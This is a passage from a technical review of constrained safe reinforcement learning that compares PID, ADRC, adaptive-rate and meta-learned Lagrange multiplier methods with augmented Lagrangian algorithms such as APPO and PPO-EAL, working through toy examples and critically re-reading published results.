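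Their runs also show why a fast integral term hurts the return. In the button task, K_I = 0.1 kept the cost under control but made the cost's share of the gradient, λ/(1 + λ), swing between its extremes, so in many iterations the agent learned almost nothing about reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn about reward in every iteration. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. In a separate test on the Point task, they raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 partway through training, and the derivative term made the cost rise to the new limit more gradually.

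One of these results is hard to reconcile with the oscillator analysis. In the toy problem, a larger η lowers the damping ratio, so a faster multiplier should make the swings take more periods to die out. Stooke and colleagues found that, without a proportional term, the swings became shorter and smaller as K_I rose, and eventually vanished. The shorter period fits the toy problem's natural frequency of √(αη), but the damping ratio does not explain the smaller size. Baelde calls this an unresolved puzzle and conjectures that policy improvements disturb the cost only within a certain band of frequencies, and that a high K_I moves the multiplier's frequency out of that band. If so, the swings should be largest at some intermediate K_I, but Baelde did not test this. Until someone does, slowing the multiplier is not a reliable way to stop oscillation in deep reinforcement learning.

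The PID multiplier keeps the old step size as K_I and adds two settings, K_P and K_D. Because measured costs are noisy, the tested version also smooths the proportional and derivative terms with two moving averages and measures the rise in cost over 15 iterations, which adds three more settings. Stooke and colleagues chose the gains by hand and took this as a sign that tuning is easy. The benefit is that a wide range of K_I works, at least in their own tests; independent tests are discussed later.

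The same paper proposes a separate remedy for the dependence on units. It multiplies the cost gradient by

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

which is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. At λ = 1, reward and cost then pull on the policy equally hard, whatever their units. To test this, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards of the Point task by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without β the three sets of runs differed dramatically. Multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing all the controller's gains by 10, as the toy problem predicts. With β, the learning curves were nearly identical across the hundredfold range.

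Balancing the gradients means the gains no longer depend on the reward scale, and it makes λ = 1 a natural starting value. However, it adds another moving average, and λ no longer expresses how much reward one unit of cost is worth. The gains still depend on the cost scale because they multiply the violation, which is measured in units of cost. In the toy problem, measuring cost in units ten times smaller would require gains ten times smaller, compared with a hundred times smaller without balancing.

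### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID gains chosen for one task rarely suit another. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything other than λ that affects the cost, including noise and the policy's own learning, as a single unknown disturbance. A small filter, called an observer, estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the controller cancels the estimated disturbance.

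The controller also follows a moving target r, which starts at the agent's initial cost and glides down to the limit at a speed c_r. Suppose the initial cost is 60 and steady, the limit is 25, c_r is 0.1 and each iteration counts as one unit of time. The target is then about 51 after 10 iterations and about 26 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in λ at the start of training, when the policy is furthest from safe. The complete rule is

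λ = (k_ap + ω·k_ad)(J_C − r) + (k_ad + ω)(J_C′ − r′) + ω·k_ap·∫(J_C − r) − r″

where ω is the speed of the observer and k_ap and k_ad are gains. The first three terms are a proportional, a derivative and an integral term. If the target is simply the limit, r′ and r″ are zero and the rule is an ordinary PID multiplier with its gains written in a different way. The method's real additions are therefore the moving target and an automatic choice of ω. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω that keeps the system stable, and estimate the constants in it during training from how abruptly the cost changes. The designer no longer sets ω but must still choose k_ap, k_ad and c_r, which is as many numbers as the PID rule has gains.

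The benefit varied with the task and the underlying algorithm. The table gives the share of training spent over the cost limit on two simulated car tasks. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm, like SAC.

| Task and algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Pushing a box, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| Reaching goals, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Reaching goals, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

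The differences in the last row are about as large as the variation between runs. Even in the best result in the table, the agent is over the limit for two fifths of its training.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the gains on the goal task with PPO and concluded that the method is robust, because every value they tried had a lower violation rate than PID (79% in that comparison) and the plain multiplier (84%). However, lowering k_ap from 1 to 0.01 cut the violation rate from 70% to 20%, a change about ten times as large as the gap between PID and the plain multiplier. The average cost also fell from 39.9 to 15.4, so the lowest violation rate came from a much more cautious agent. The violation rate also depended on the speed of the moving target, at 34% for c_r = 0.05 and 63% for c_r = 0.25.

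The moving target seems to contribute more than the observer. Removing the moving target raised the violation rate on the goal task from 33% to 65%, while removing the automatic ω raised it to 54%.

### Learning rates that follow the multiplier

Because λ scales the cost part of the policy gradient, a learning rate that suits a low λ may be too large for a high one. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) compares two learning rates with λ held constant, in a task where a simulated car has to drive fast under a cost limit of 10. A rate of 0.0006 did better at λ = 1, and 0.0003 did better at λ = 5.

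They therefore tie the policy's learning rate to λ, using either of two formulas:

H₁/(λ + H₂) or H₁′/(λ + H₂′)²

Both come from minimising an upper bound on the error remaining after a policy step. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian, with its sign flipped, is strongly convex in the policy's parameters (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). Chen and colleagues concede that this is generally false in reinforcement learning, although it may hold close to a local optimum. With their values of H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3, the learning rate halves from 0.00025 at λ = 1 to 0.000125 at λ = 5, as it does in the experiment. PPO-Lag's division by 1 + λ has a similar purpose. For plain gradient steps, it is equivalent to a learning rate proportional to 1/(1 + λ).

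This method removes the constant learning rate but adds two new constants. It also still has the three gains of the PID rule that sets λ, which Chen and colleagues left at their library's defaults. The same values of the two new constants worked on all four of their tasks, where the method matched or beat the best constant learning rate.

To test robustness on the car task, they multiplied the constant rate, H₁ and H₁′ by factors between 0.2 and 4, with five runs for each of eight settings. The average return varied much less across the settings when the learning rate was tied to λ, with a standard deviation of about 15 for either formula, against 41 for the constant rate. The adaptive rates did not visibly help keep the cost within the limit. The average cost exceeded it in three of the eight settings with the constant rate, four with the first formula and three with the second.

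### Learning the safety threshold

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lets the algorithm choose the limit. Unlike in the usual set-up, an episode ends at the first violation. A safety critic estimates the probability of a failure, giving less weight to failures further ahead, and a threshold ε caps that estimate. The threshold starts at 1, and the algorithm adjusts it throughout training.

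1. The algorithm updates λ and then the policy in the usual way, using the current ε.
2. It draws a fresh sample of past states and estimates the reward and the risk of the updated policy there.
3. It works out how a slightly different ε would have changed the policy update, and through it a second objective that combines the two estimates.
4. It moves ε in the direction that improves this second objective.

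A gradient that passes through a training step in this way is called a meta-gradient. The algorithm uses another meta-gradient to set the weight on randomness in SAC's objective.

Meta SAC-Lag removes two settings, the threshold and the target for exploration, but adds a learning rate for each of the two learned quantities and a choice of second objective. Honari and colleagues tried an alternative objective, which led to more violations on four of their five tasks. They also still had to set the starting multiplier for each task, using 10 on two tasks, 100 on two others and 1,000 on the fifth.

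The results were mixed. The comparison is with SAC-Lag using a fixed threshold that they had tuned for each task.

| Task | Violation rate, fixed threshold | Violation rate, learned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Running humanoid | 42% | 49% |
| Closing a drawer | 69% | 20% |
| Driving in a circle | 10% | 31% |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | 66% | 0.4% |
| Turning an egg without dropping it | 21% | 11% |

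Honari and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to pour coffee into a cup, counting collisions and spills as violations. The resulting policy performed about as well as policies they had trained in simulation and then moved to the arm.

A more basic drawback of a learned threshold is that training cannot discover what the designer will accept, which is what a cost limit is supposed to express. If the algorithm can raise the limit, a policy that stays under it may still be more dangerous than the designer would allow. The learned ε is better understood as an internal training setting, and the designer still has to compare the actual violation rate with a standard chosen in advance.

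### Resonance when conditions change slowly

All of these methods were designed for tasks in which the same policy always has the same expected cost. Baelde studies what happens when that cost varies in a cycle. The motivating case is an agent that bids for online advertising space under a daily budget. The same bid buys a different number of views at 3 a.m. and at 9 p.m., so the policy's effect on spending rises and falls every day.

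If only the level of the cost moves up and down, λ oscillates by a bounded amount. If the sensitivity of the cost to the policy changes, the oscillations can grow, as when a child pumps a playground swing by shifting weight twice per cycle. Baelde's analysis shows that this growth requires the policy and the multiplier to use different information about the cost, as they do in PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag. The policy learns from a cost critic, which reflects past experience and lags behind a changing environment, while the multiplier responds to the measured cost. When the same variation reaches both, their effects cancel and the resonance disappears. Otherwise the oscillations grow once the mismatch, as a fraction of the average sensitivity, exceeds 4ζ. In the toy problem with a policy step 100 times the multiplier step, ζ is 0.1, so the threshold is a 40% variation in sensitivity that is present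 in the measured cost but missing from the critic.

Baelde tested this with SAC-Lag on a simple task with one action per episode. The sensitivity of the cost varied by 40% in a regular cycle, and the replay buffer covered many cycles, so the critic learned only the average. With a multiplier step 100 times the policy step, λ locked into large swings at half the cycle's frequency in 29 of the 50 runs, which were spread over five cycle frequencies. At the frequency where locking was most common, the return was 0.227, compared with 0.248 when the sensitivity did not vary. The constraint was still satisfied on average, so a designer who checked only the average cost would miss the swings, as in the toy problem, where the cost alternates between 39 and 11. When the multiplier step was only 10 times the policy step, λ did not lock in any of the 10 runs at the frequency where locking had been most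 common.

Two remedies worked. When Baelde gave the cost critic the current position in the cycle as an input, none of 75 runs locked, and the loss of return halved to 0.238. The remaining loss came from λ's ordinary response to the changing cost. Adding a proportional term, as in the PID multiplier, cut locked runs from 29 to 2 out of 50, with a return of 0.232. The linear theory had predicted that this term would fail at the main frequency, but the oscillator equation omits λ's floor at zero. The term succeeded because the swings were large enough to push λ down to that floor, which interrupted the build-up.

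Baelde's main recommendation is to use the same cost estimate to update the policy and the multiplier. The drawback is that any constant error in the critic then shifts the effective limit. If the critic underestimates the cost by 3, the true cost will settle 3 above the set limit, but a designer can measure this offset and correct for it.

The experiment used plain gradient steps for the policy, so it does not cover agents that use Adam. The resonance is also slow. Baelde estimates that at OmniSafe's default step sizes, the most dangerous cycle lasts about 970 multiplier updates, nearly twice the length of the 500-iteration training run in OmniSafe's tutorial. The resonance is therefore mainly a risk for agents that keep learning for a long time in a changing environment, as the bidding agent does.

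## What the augmented Lagrangian adds

An augmented Lagrangian changes the policy's objective by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, whereas the controllers in the previous section change how the multiplier λ is updated. The method still needs λ, because a quadratic penalty alone cannot hold the cost at the limit.

### The quadratic penalty alone

Without a multiplier, the agent would maximise

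J_R − (ρ/2)·[g]₊²

Here ρ is the penalty parameter, and [g]₊ is the violation g when g is positive and zero otherwise. In the toy problem, the best return at cost c is 10√c and the limit is 25. At the limit, one more unit of cost adds about 1 point of return. The penalty's slope is ρg, which is zero at the limit, so going slightly over increases the return minus the penalty, whatever the value of ρ. The agent stops where the slopes of the return and the penalty match, at 5/√c = ρ(c − 25).

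The resulting cost falls from 57.9 with ρ = 0.02 to 29.6 with ρ = 0.2, 25.5 with ρ = 2 and 25.05 with ρ = 20. For large ρ the violation is close to λ*/ρ, where λ* is the right multiplier, so it disappears only as ρ grows without bound. The classical penalty method therefore solves the problem repeatedly with ever larger values of ρ. *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method before presenting better ones.

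### Deriving the augmented Lagrangian

A moderate ρ is enough if the penalty starts below the limit. With ρ = 0.2 and a penalty that starts at a cost of 20, the penalty's slope at the limit of 25 is 0.2 × 5 = 1. This matches the slope of the return, so the agent stops exactly at the limit. The right shift is λ*/ρ, which is 5 here, so finding the shift is equivalent to finding the multiplier.

The standard derivation arrives at the same shifted penalty by turning the inequality into an equality.

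1. Write the constraint g ≤ 0 as g + s = 0, with s ≥ 0. The slack variable s is the part of the cost allowance that the policy leaves unused.
2. Add a multiplier term and a quadratic term for this equality, which gives J_R − λ(g + s) − (ρ/2)(g + s)².
3. Choose the s that maximises this expression, which is s = max(0, −g − λ/ρ).
4. Substitute that value back in, so that s drops out.

The result is the augmented Lagrangian:

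L_ρ(π, λ) = J_R − (1/2ρ)·([λ + ρg]₊² − λ²)

When g is above −λ/ρ, the augmented Lagrangian equals J_R − λg − (ρ/2)g², which is the plain Lagrangian minus a quadratic penalty. When g is below −λ/ρ, it equals J_R plus a constant, so only the return matters.

The multiplier update comes from the gradient, which is ∇J_R − [λ + ρg]₊·∇J_C. The plain Lagrangian has the same gradient when its multiplier is [λ + ρg]₊. Once the agent has found the best policy for the current λ, that number is the natural next value:

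λ ← [λ + ρg]₊

This update is dual ascent with ρ as the step size. λ stops changing only if g = 0, or if λ = 0 and the policy is within the limit, which is complementary slackness. ρ does not need to be infinite for this to hold.

Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell independently published the augmented Lagrangian method for equality constraints in 1969, calling it the method of multipliers. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar extended it to inequalities a few years later, using the slack variable. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (2025) describes the method of multipliers as an improvement on the penalty method.

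### The penalty starts below the limit

The augmented Lagrangian puts a weight on cost before the policy reaches the limit, because the threshold is −λ/ρ. Some algorithms use a simpler form, J_R − λg − (ρ/2)[g]₊², which applies the quadratic term only when g is positive. Deng and colleagues use that form for problems with whole-number variables. The table compares the weight on one more unit of cost in the toy problem, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.2.

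| Cost | Plain Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian | Quadratic term on positive g only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 22.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Starting early does not make the augmented Lagrangian more cautious, because its weight is lower than λ when the cost is below the limit of 25, so the cost can rise towards the limit. Above the limit, its weight is higher than λ.

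The difference between the two forms matters when λ is too high. Suppose λ is 1.2 and the update's step size is 0.2. With the augmented Lagrangian, the cost is 24.1 and the update lowers λ to 1.02. The simpler form gives no correction below the limit, so the cost drops to 17.4, as it does with the plain Lagrangian, and the update lowers λ to zero. The simpler form therefore damps only the swings above the limit.

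### Raising the penalty parameter

Textbook versions adjust ρ as they go. In the practical algorithm that Deng and colleagues give, each round starts by finding a nearly optimal policy for the current λ and ρ. The next step depends on whether the violation is within a tolerance:

- If it is, the algorithm updates λ, keeps ρ and tightens the tolerance.
- If it is not, the algorithm keeps λ and multiplies ρ by a constant factor.

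*Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) puts this factor between 2 and 10. Other versions raise ρ when the violation has not shrunk enough since the previous round. Deng and colleagues measure violation as the size of max(g, −λ/ρ), so a policy well under the limit also fails the test if λ is still clearly positive.

Under these rules ρ can only rise. That is harmless when the algorithm can compute the violation exactly. In reinforcement learning the measured cost is noisy, so one unlucky batch can raise ρ for the rest of training.

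### A safer multiplier update and a harder policy problem

Suppose λ is off by a small error e in the toy problem, and the agent fully solves for the best policy in each round. Near the limit, the slope of the return falls by 0.02 for each unit of cost. Setting that slope equal to λ + ρg gives a violation of −e/(ρ + 0.02), and the update leaves an error of

e_next = 0.02/(ρ + 0.02) · e

The factor is always between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks at every update and never changes sign. In plain dual ascent the factor was 1 − 50η, which is negative when η is above 0.02.

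| η or ρ | Error factor, plain | Error factor, augmented | Curvature of the augmented objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.2 | −9 | 0.09 | 11 times |
| 2 | −99 | 0.01 | 101 times |

Starting from λ = 0 with ρ = 0.02, the costs in the first four rounds are 57.9, 34.6, 29.0 and 26.8. With ρ = 0.2, three rounds are enough, with costs of 29.6, 25.4 and 25.0. A perfectly chosen η makes the plain method even faster, but choosing it requires knowing the curvature of the frontier. With the augmented Lagrangian, a poor choice of ρ slows the multiplier down but does not make it unstable.

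The last column shows the drawback of adding the penalty. The penalty adds ρ to the curvature of the objective, which rises from 0.02 to 0.22 at ρ = 0.2. Gradient steps overshoot when the step size exceeds 1/curvature and diverge when it exceeds 2/curvature, so the largest stable policy step size drops from 100 to about 9.

A shorter step matters because a neural policy has thousands of parameters, and the penalty steepens the objective only in directions that change the cost. Suppose another direction affects the return, with a curvature of 0.02, but not the cost. With a step of 1/0.22, the longest that does not overshoot in the steep direction, each update removes 9% of the error in the other direction. At ρ = 20, each update removes only 0.1%, and halving the error takes about 700 updates. Optimisation researchers call such a problem ill-conditioned, and this ill-conditioning is why the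 pure penalty method, which relies on a huge ρ, works badly in practice.

Solving for the best policy in every round takes too much computation with neural networks. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, analyse a version that takes one policy step per round and moves λ only a fraction η/ρ of the way towards [λ + ρg]₊, where ρ acts much like the proportional gain of a PID multiplier. They show that raising ρ damps the oscillations near a solution and, past some threshold, removes them, but also worsens the conditioning without limit. The threshold depends on the solution that training is meant to find, so they conclude that users still have to tune ρ.

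A value of ρ transfers between tasks no better than a value of the step size η, because both depend on the units of reward and cost in the same way.

### When the frontier is straight

The quadratic term helps most where the plain method fails completely, as it does on the straight frontier discussed earlier. That frontier runs from a policy with a cost of 10 and a return of 20 to one with a cost of 40 and a return of 60, and we assume that no costs outside this range are possible. Because the frontier is straight, with a slope of 4/3, no fixed λ reliably selects a policy at the cost limit of 25. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, plain dual ascent alternates forever between λ = 0, where the cost is 40, and λ = 1.5, where the cost is 10.

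With the quadratic term, each λ has a single best cost, 25 + (4/3 − λ)/ρ, as long as that value lies on the line. This cost changes smoothly with λ. At ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the agent settles at a cost of 38.3. The violation of 13.3 raises λ to 4/3, and the next policy has a cost of exactly 25.

Straight stretches are normal in small problems. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear. The frontier of a linear program consists of straight segments joined at corners, so the limit lies on a segment unless it coincides with a corner.

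The frontier of a neural policy can even fall below the straight line, because the network may be unable to mix two behaviours. Suppose the best return at a cost of 25 is 35.5, where the straight line would give 40. With λ = 4/3, both ends of the line have a Lagrangian value of 40, while the policy at the limit has 35.5, and no other multiplier makes it the best choice either. If the frontier is a parabola, its upward curvature is 0.04, and any ρ above 0.04 outweighs that curvature and makes a cost of 25 optimal.

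Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien build on the general form of this result. Under standard regularity conditions, every strict local solution of a constrained problem has a finite value of ρ above which the augmented Lagrangian is convex near that solution. This guarantee is local, and Deng and colleagues note that ρ may still have to go to infinity for the global optimum of the augmented problem to match that of the constrained one. Penalizing the violation itself rather than its square often avoids this, but that penalty has a kink at the constraint limit, which makes gradient methods harder to use.

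### The square of an average

PPO and SAC can maximise the plain Lagrangian because it amounts to a reward of r − λc at each step. No fixed reward per step adds up to the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic term, because that term squares an expected cost.

Penalising the squared violation of each episode separately would also penalise variance in episode cost. The policy mentioned earlier, with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth, meets the limit exactly, so g and g² are both zero. Its squared violation per episode averages 5,625, which is the variance of its episode cost. A penalty on that average would push the agent hard towards predictable costs even though it already meets the limit.

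An algorithm can avoid this problem by working with the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian, which needs only the current violation in addition to what PPO-Lag already uses. It can estimate the violation as ĝ from recent episodes and then use the weight [λ + ρĝ]₊ wherever PPO-Lag uses λ. Lu and colleagues point out that the reward and cost critics can stay separate, since the combined value is the reward value minus this weight times the cost value.

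The weight on cost now depends on the policy and falls when the policy lowers its cost, so the effective reward changes as the agent learns. Lu and colleagues note that the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that follow it, assumes a fixed reward. The usual convergence proofs for policy gradients therefore do not apply directly.

The gradient is also hard to estimate because it contains the product of two expectations, g and ∇J_C. Multiplying two estimates from the same data gives a biased result, since their errors are correlated. *A Stochastic Composite Augmented Lagrangian Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) addresses a severe form of this problem. Its constraints come from the Bellman equation and apply to every state and action, so each one involves an average over possible next states. An unbiased estimate would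 need two independent next states from the same starting point, but the agent observes only one. The method avoids this problem by training a network for the multipliers and using its output in place of the unknown average. A cost limit is much easier to handle because it involves a single average over whole episodes, and a batch of 20 episodes already gives a usable estimate with a modest bias.

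Noise is the bigger concern, because ρ multiplies every error in ĝ. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 4.5. At ρ = 0.02, an error of that size moves the weight on cost by about 0.09, which is small next to the right value of 1. At ρ = 0.2, it moves the weight by about 0.9, so ordinary sampling error can nearly double the weight or nearly remove it. The value of ρ that made the toy problem converge in three rounds would therefore make the policy update erratic here, unless the designer collects more episodes per batch or smooths the estimate. Smoothing adds a delay, which cancels some of the damping from the quadratic term.

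### A guarantee for the final policy

Most convergence results for primal-dual methods concern a mixture of policies, where the user stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each episode. The mixture comes close to meeting the limit on average, but a single policy drawn from it may violate the limit badly, and storing thousands of neural networks takes a lot of memory. In practice people deploy the last policy, which those results do not cover. In May 2026, Lu and colleagues proved a guarantee for the last policy of an augmented Lagrangian method.

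The algorithm starts with the multiplier λ at 0 and keeps ρ constant. In round t, it finds a policy whose augmented objective is within a constant times 1/t² of the maximum, then updates λ with a step size of ρ/2. For any positive ρ, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², the final policy's return is within about ε of the best possible, and its cost is at most about ε over the limit.

Lu and colleagues prove this by describing each policy by its occupation measure, as in the proof that the duality gap is zero. Return and cost are linear in that measure, so the augmented objective is concave in the measure, though not in the policy. They can then apply an existing convergence theorem for concave problems with linear constraints and convert the solution back into a policy.

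This leaves the question of how to solve each round. For policies stored in a table, they use a method that adds to each action's probability an amount proportional to its estimated value, and then replaces the result with the nearest set of valid probabilities. They prove that it reaches the required accuracy under two main conditions:

- Every state has some chance of being the starting state. The bound gets worse as the smallest of these chances shrinks.
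- At least one policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare.

The analysis also assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the noise in ĝ. Each successive round needs more gradient evaluations, and the total is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so making the answer ten times more accurate takes a million times as many evaluations. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods have much better rates for tabular problems, including one proportional to 1/ε², but those methods do not extend easily to large problems. The number of evaluations per round also grows with ρ, because a larger ρ makes the objective more sharply curved, as in the toy problem.

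The result extends to log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of each action's probability is a weighted sum of given features, apart from a normalising constant. The rate stays the same, but the proof requires the error from representing each updated policy with those features to shrink in proportion to ε¹⁶. At ε = 0.1, this error must be a constant times 10⁻¹⁶, so the features must in effect be able to represent every intermediate policy almost perfectly. The theorem does not cover neural networks.

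On a grid world with 21 states, where the agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the augmented Lagrangian method converged smoothly to the best return with zero constraint violation. Two earlier methods with guarantees for the last policy also converged without visible oscillation, so the quadratic term is not the only way to prevent it. When the policy used 60 features instead of a table, PPO-Lag did about as well as the augmented method.

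Lu and colleagues also tested neural policies on three velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25, 10 million steps per run and five runs per method. They approximated the solution to each round with ten updates of either PPO or SPMA, a newer policy-gradient algorithm. The table gives the final policy's average return, with its average violation in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lag | Augmented, with PPO | Augmented, with SPMA |
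|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,224 (−5.0) | 3,043 (+2.4) | 3,202 (−2.7) |
| Half-cheetah | 3,010 (−7.7) | 2,934 (−7.1) | 2,933 (−0.7) |
| Hopper | 1,675 (−6.6) | 1,644 (−9.9) | 1,687 (−6.1) |

The fairest comparison is between the first two columns, since both use PPO. PPO-Lag had the higher return on all three tasks, although only the gap on half-cheetah is larger than the uncertainty, and its average cost was always under the limit. It achieved both even though Lu and colleagues had removed the rescaling by λ that OmniSafe builds into it. Their figures do not support their conclusion that the SPMA version satisfies the constraint most consistently, with the smallest violations in the worst cases. On hopper, the worst cost was 2.9 under the limit for the augmented version with PPO, 2.7 under for the SPMA version and 7.7 over for PPO-Lag. On the other two tasks, PPO-Lag's worst recorded cost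 was under the limit, while the SPMA version's worst was 7.2 over on ant and 1.9 over on half-cheetah.

The practical algorithm also has more settings than the theoretical one. The theorem fixes the multiplier's step size at ρ/2, but in the experiments Lu and colleagues tuned it separately, along with ρ, by grid search. They tested ρ between 0.0001 and 1, and results were generally stable at the lower values. Varying the number of policy updates per round from 1 to 20 made little difference. The multiplier's step size mattered more for the SPMA version than for the PPO one, so even with the quadratic term, the SPMA version still depended on the setting that causes trouble in the plain method.

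## Augmented Lagrangian algorithms for neural policies

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms that use the quadratic penalty differ in which violation they square, whether the penalty starts at the limit or below it, and how they set its weight ρ. Two early examples, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, combined an augmented Lagrangian with a world model, a learned simulator in which the agent can train. The algorithms below work without one. Every comparison between them was run by researchers who were proposing one of the methods compared, so they had more reason to tune that method than the others.

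### The full augmented Lagrangian in PPO

Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gave PPO the full augmented Lagrangian, in which the penalty starts below the limit. Their algorithm, APPO, squares the average violation g. This violation changes as the policy moves away from the one that gathered the batch, so APPO adds a correction to the measured value. It computes the correction from the cost advantages and clips it much as PPO clips the reward part. One round has four steps:

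1. Run the current policy and measure its violation.
2. Improve the policy on the augmented objective.
3. Set λ to [λ + ρg]₊.
4. Multiply ρ by a constant factor if the size of max(g, −λ/ρ) exceeds 1/ρ.

Multiplying both sides of the test in step 4 by ρ shows that ρ grows whenever λ has just moved by more than 1. That takes a violation of 5 at ρ = 0.2 and 1 at ρ = 1. In the earlier example, the mean cost of 20 episodes had a standard error of about 4.5. With that much noise, a policy exactly at the limit would trigger the test at ρ = 1 in at least two batches out of five, and the rule never lowers or caps ρ. Like λ, the test also depends on the units of reward and cost.

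Dai and colleagues prove that the augmented problem has the same solutions as the constrained one when ρ is above some finite threshold. They also show that, near the solution, a larger ρ shrinks the constraint violation caused by a given error in λ, as in the toy problem. Because the threshold isn't known in advance, APPO raises ρ during training.

The tests of APPO covered eight simulated tasks. There were four types of task (running under a speed limit, circling inside a boundary, reaching goals and pressing buttons), each tested with two different robots. The cost limits ranged from 3 to 103. APPO, the plain Lagrangian baseline and the PID multiplier all had mean costs under the limit on all eight tasks. The methods differed in return. APPO had a higher return than the plain method on the Point goal task (23.6 against 16.2) and the Point button task (8.6 against 6.6), while the two tied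 at 28.1 on the Car goal task. Many of these averages are very uncertain. On the Car button task, APPO's mean cost was 23.9 with a 95% confidence interval of ±52.3, far too wide to establish that the true mean is under 25.

The training curves are better evidence for the quadratic term. On the ant-running task, the plain method's cost swung around the limit and λ lagged behind it, while APPO's cost settled close to the limit. The plain method also oscillated at the other two limits tried on this task. In another experiment, several methods were tuned at a limit of 50 on the Point goal task, and the limit was then lowered to 25 without retuning. APPO adapted to the new limit. A version without λ, a pure quadratic penalty, controlled the cost less well, as the theory predicts.

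### A constant weight, tested on robots

In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) hold ρ constant and set it equal to the multiplier's step size η. They use the simpler objective from the previous section, whose quadratic term applies only above the limit. They update λ once per batch of experience, whereas APPO's pseudocode updates it after every minibatch.

They justify this objective with a theorem. According to the theorem, when ρ is above a finite threshold and λ is close enough to its best value, any stationary point of the objective that is within the limit is a local solution of the constrained problem. The toy problem from the earlier sections contradicts this. With a limit of 25 and λ = 1.2, the objective has its maximum at a cost of 17.4 and a return of 41.7. That policy is within the limit but is not a local solution, because raising the cost slightly would improve the return,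 which can reach 50 within the limit. Any λ slightly above its best value of 1 causes the same problem. The algorithm can still reach the solution because later updates lower λ, but the theorem does not explain this.

A second version adds a term to the multiplier update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·g + k·(change in cost since the last update))

Apart from the effect of the floor at zero, the new term makes λ respond to the current level of cost, like the proportional term of a PID multiplier, although Ding and colleagues describe it as momentum, or a derivative term. This is because λ is a running total, and the changes in cost since the start add up to the current cost minus the starting cost. Stooke and colleagues found the same damping effect for the proportional term.

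The experiments used physical limits, such as a joint speed below 1 radian per second. The cost was the share of time steps that broke such a limit, and the permitted share ranged from 1% down to 0.005%. The table gives the average reward over the last 100 training iterations and marks the runs that Ding and colleagues counted as failing a safety requirement.

| Task | PPO-Lag | APPO | PPO-EAL | PPO-EAL with the extra term |
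|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 597.4 | 596.4 (fails) | 597.2 | 597.7 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 575.3 | 565.8 | 576.3 | 577.3 |
| Moving a robot arm to a target | 18.7 | 33.8 | 35.4 (marginal) | 33.7 |
| Walking on four legs | 27.1 | 26.9 (fails) | 27.5 | 27.6 |

PPO-Lag passed on all four tasks. Its reward was close to PPO-EAL's on three of them and about half as high on the arm task, where it committed only about half of the permitted violations.

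APPO's two failures may come from the units of cost. Violations here are around 0.01, and a violation that small raises ρ only if ρ is already above 100. In these units the growth rule would probably never take effect, and APPO would keep its initial weight.

The results for the walking robot also depend heavily on the random seed. When Ding and colleagues repeated the task with five seeds, PPO-EAL met every limit in one run and narrowly failed to in another. With the extra term, it met every limit in two runs and narrowly failed to in a third. The figures in the main comparison come from a seed on which both versions passed. Ding and colleagues report no repeated runs for PPO-Lag or APPO, so the comparison does not show that PPO-EAL is safer than PPO-Lag on this task.

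Ding and colleagues then varied ρ on the same task. The robot met the requirements with ρ at 1, 10 and 20 times the default, and failed at 50 and 100 times. They suggest that a large quadratic penalty dominates the policy gradient and amplifies noise. That agrees with the theory, but differences between seeds could produce the same pattern. Two of the three passing settings passed only on their final value, and their average violation rate over the last 100 iterations was above one of the limits.

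Meeting new limits without retuning was harder. PPO-EAL passed on one of six combinations of limits, while the version with the extra term passed on three and narrowly missed on another. Some failures are unsurprising, because the strictest torque limit allowed only one violation in 100,000 steps. But PPO-EAL also failed when the torque limit was looser than the original, because the joints then went out of position too often.

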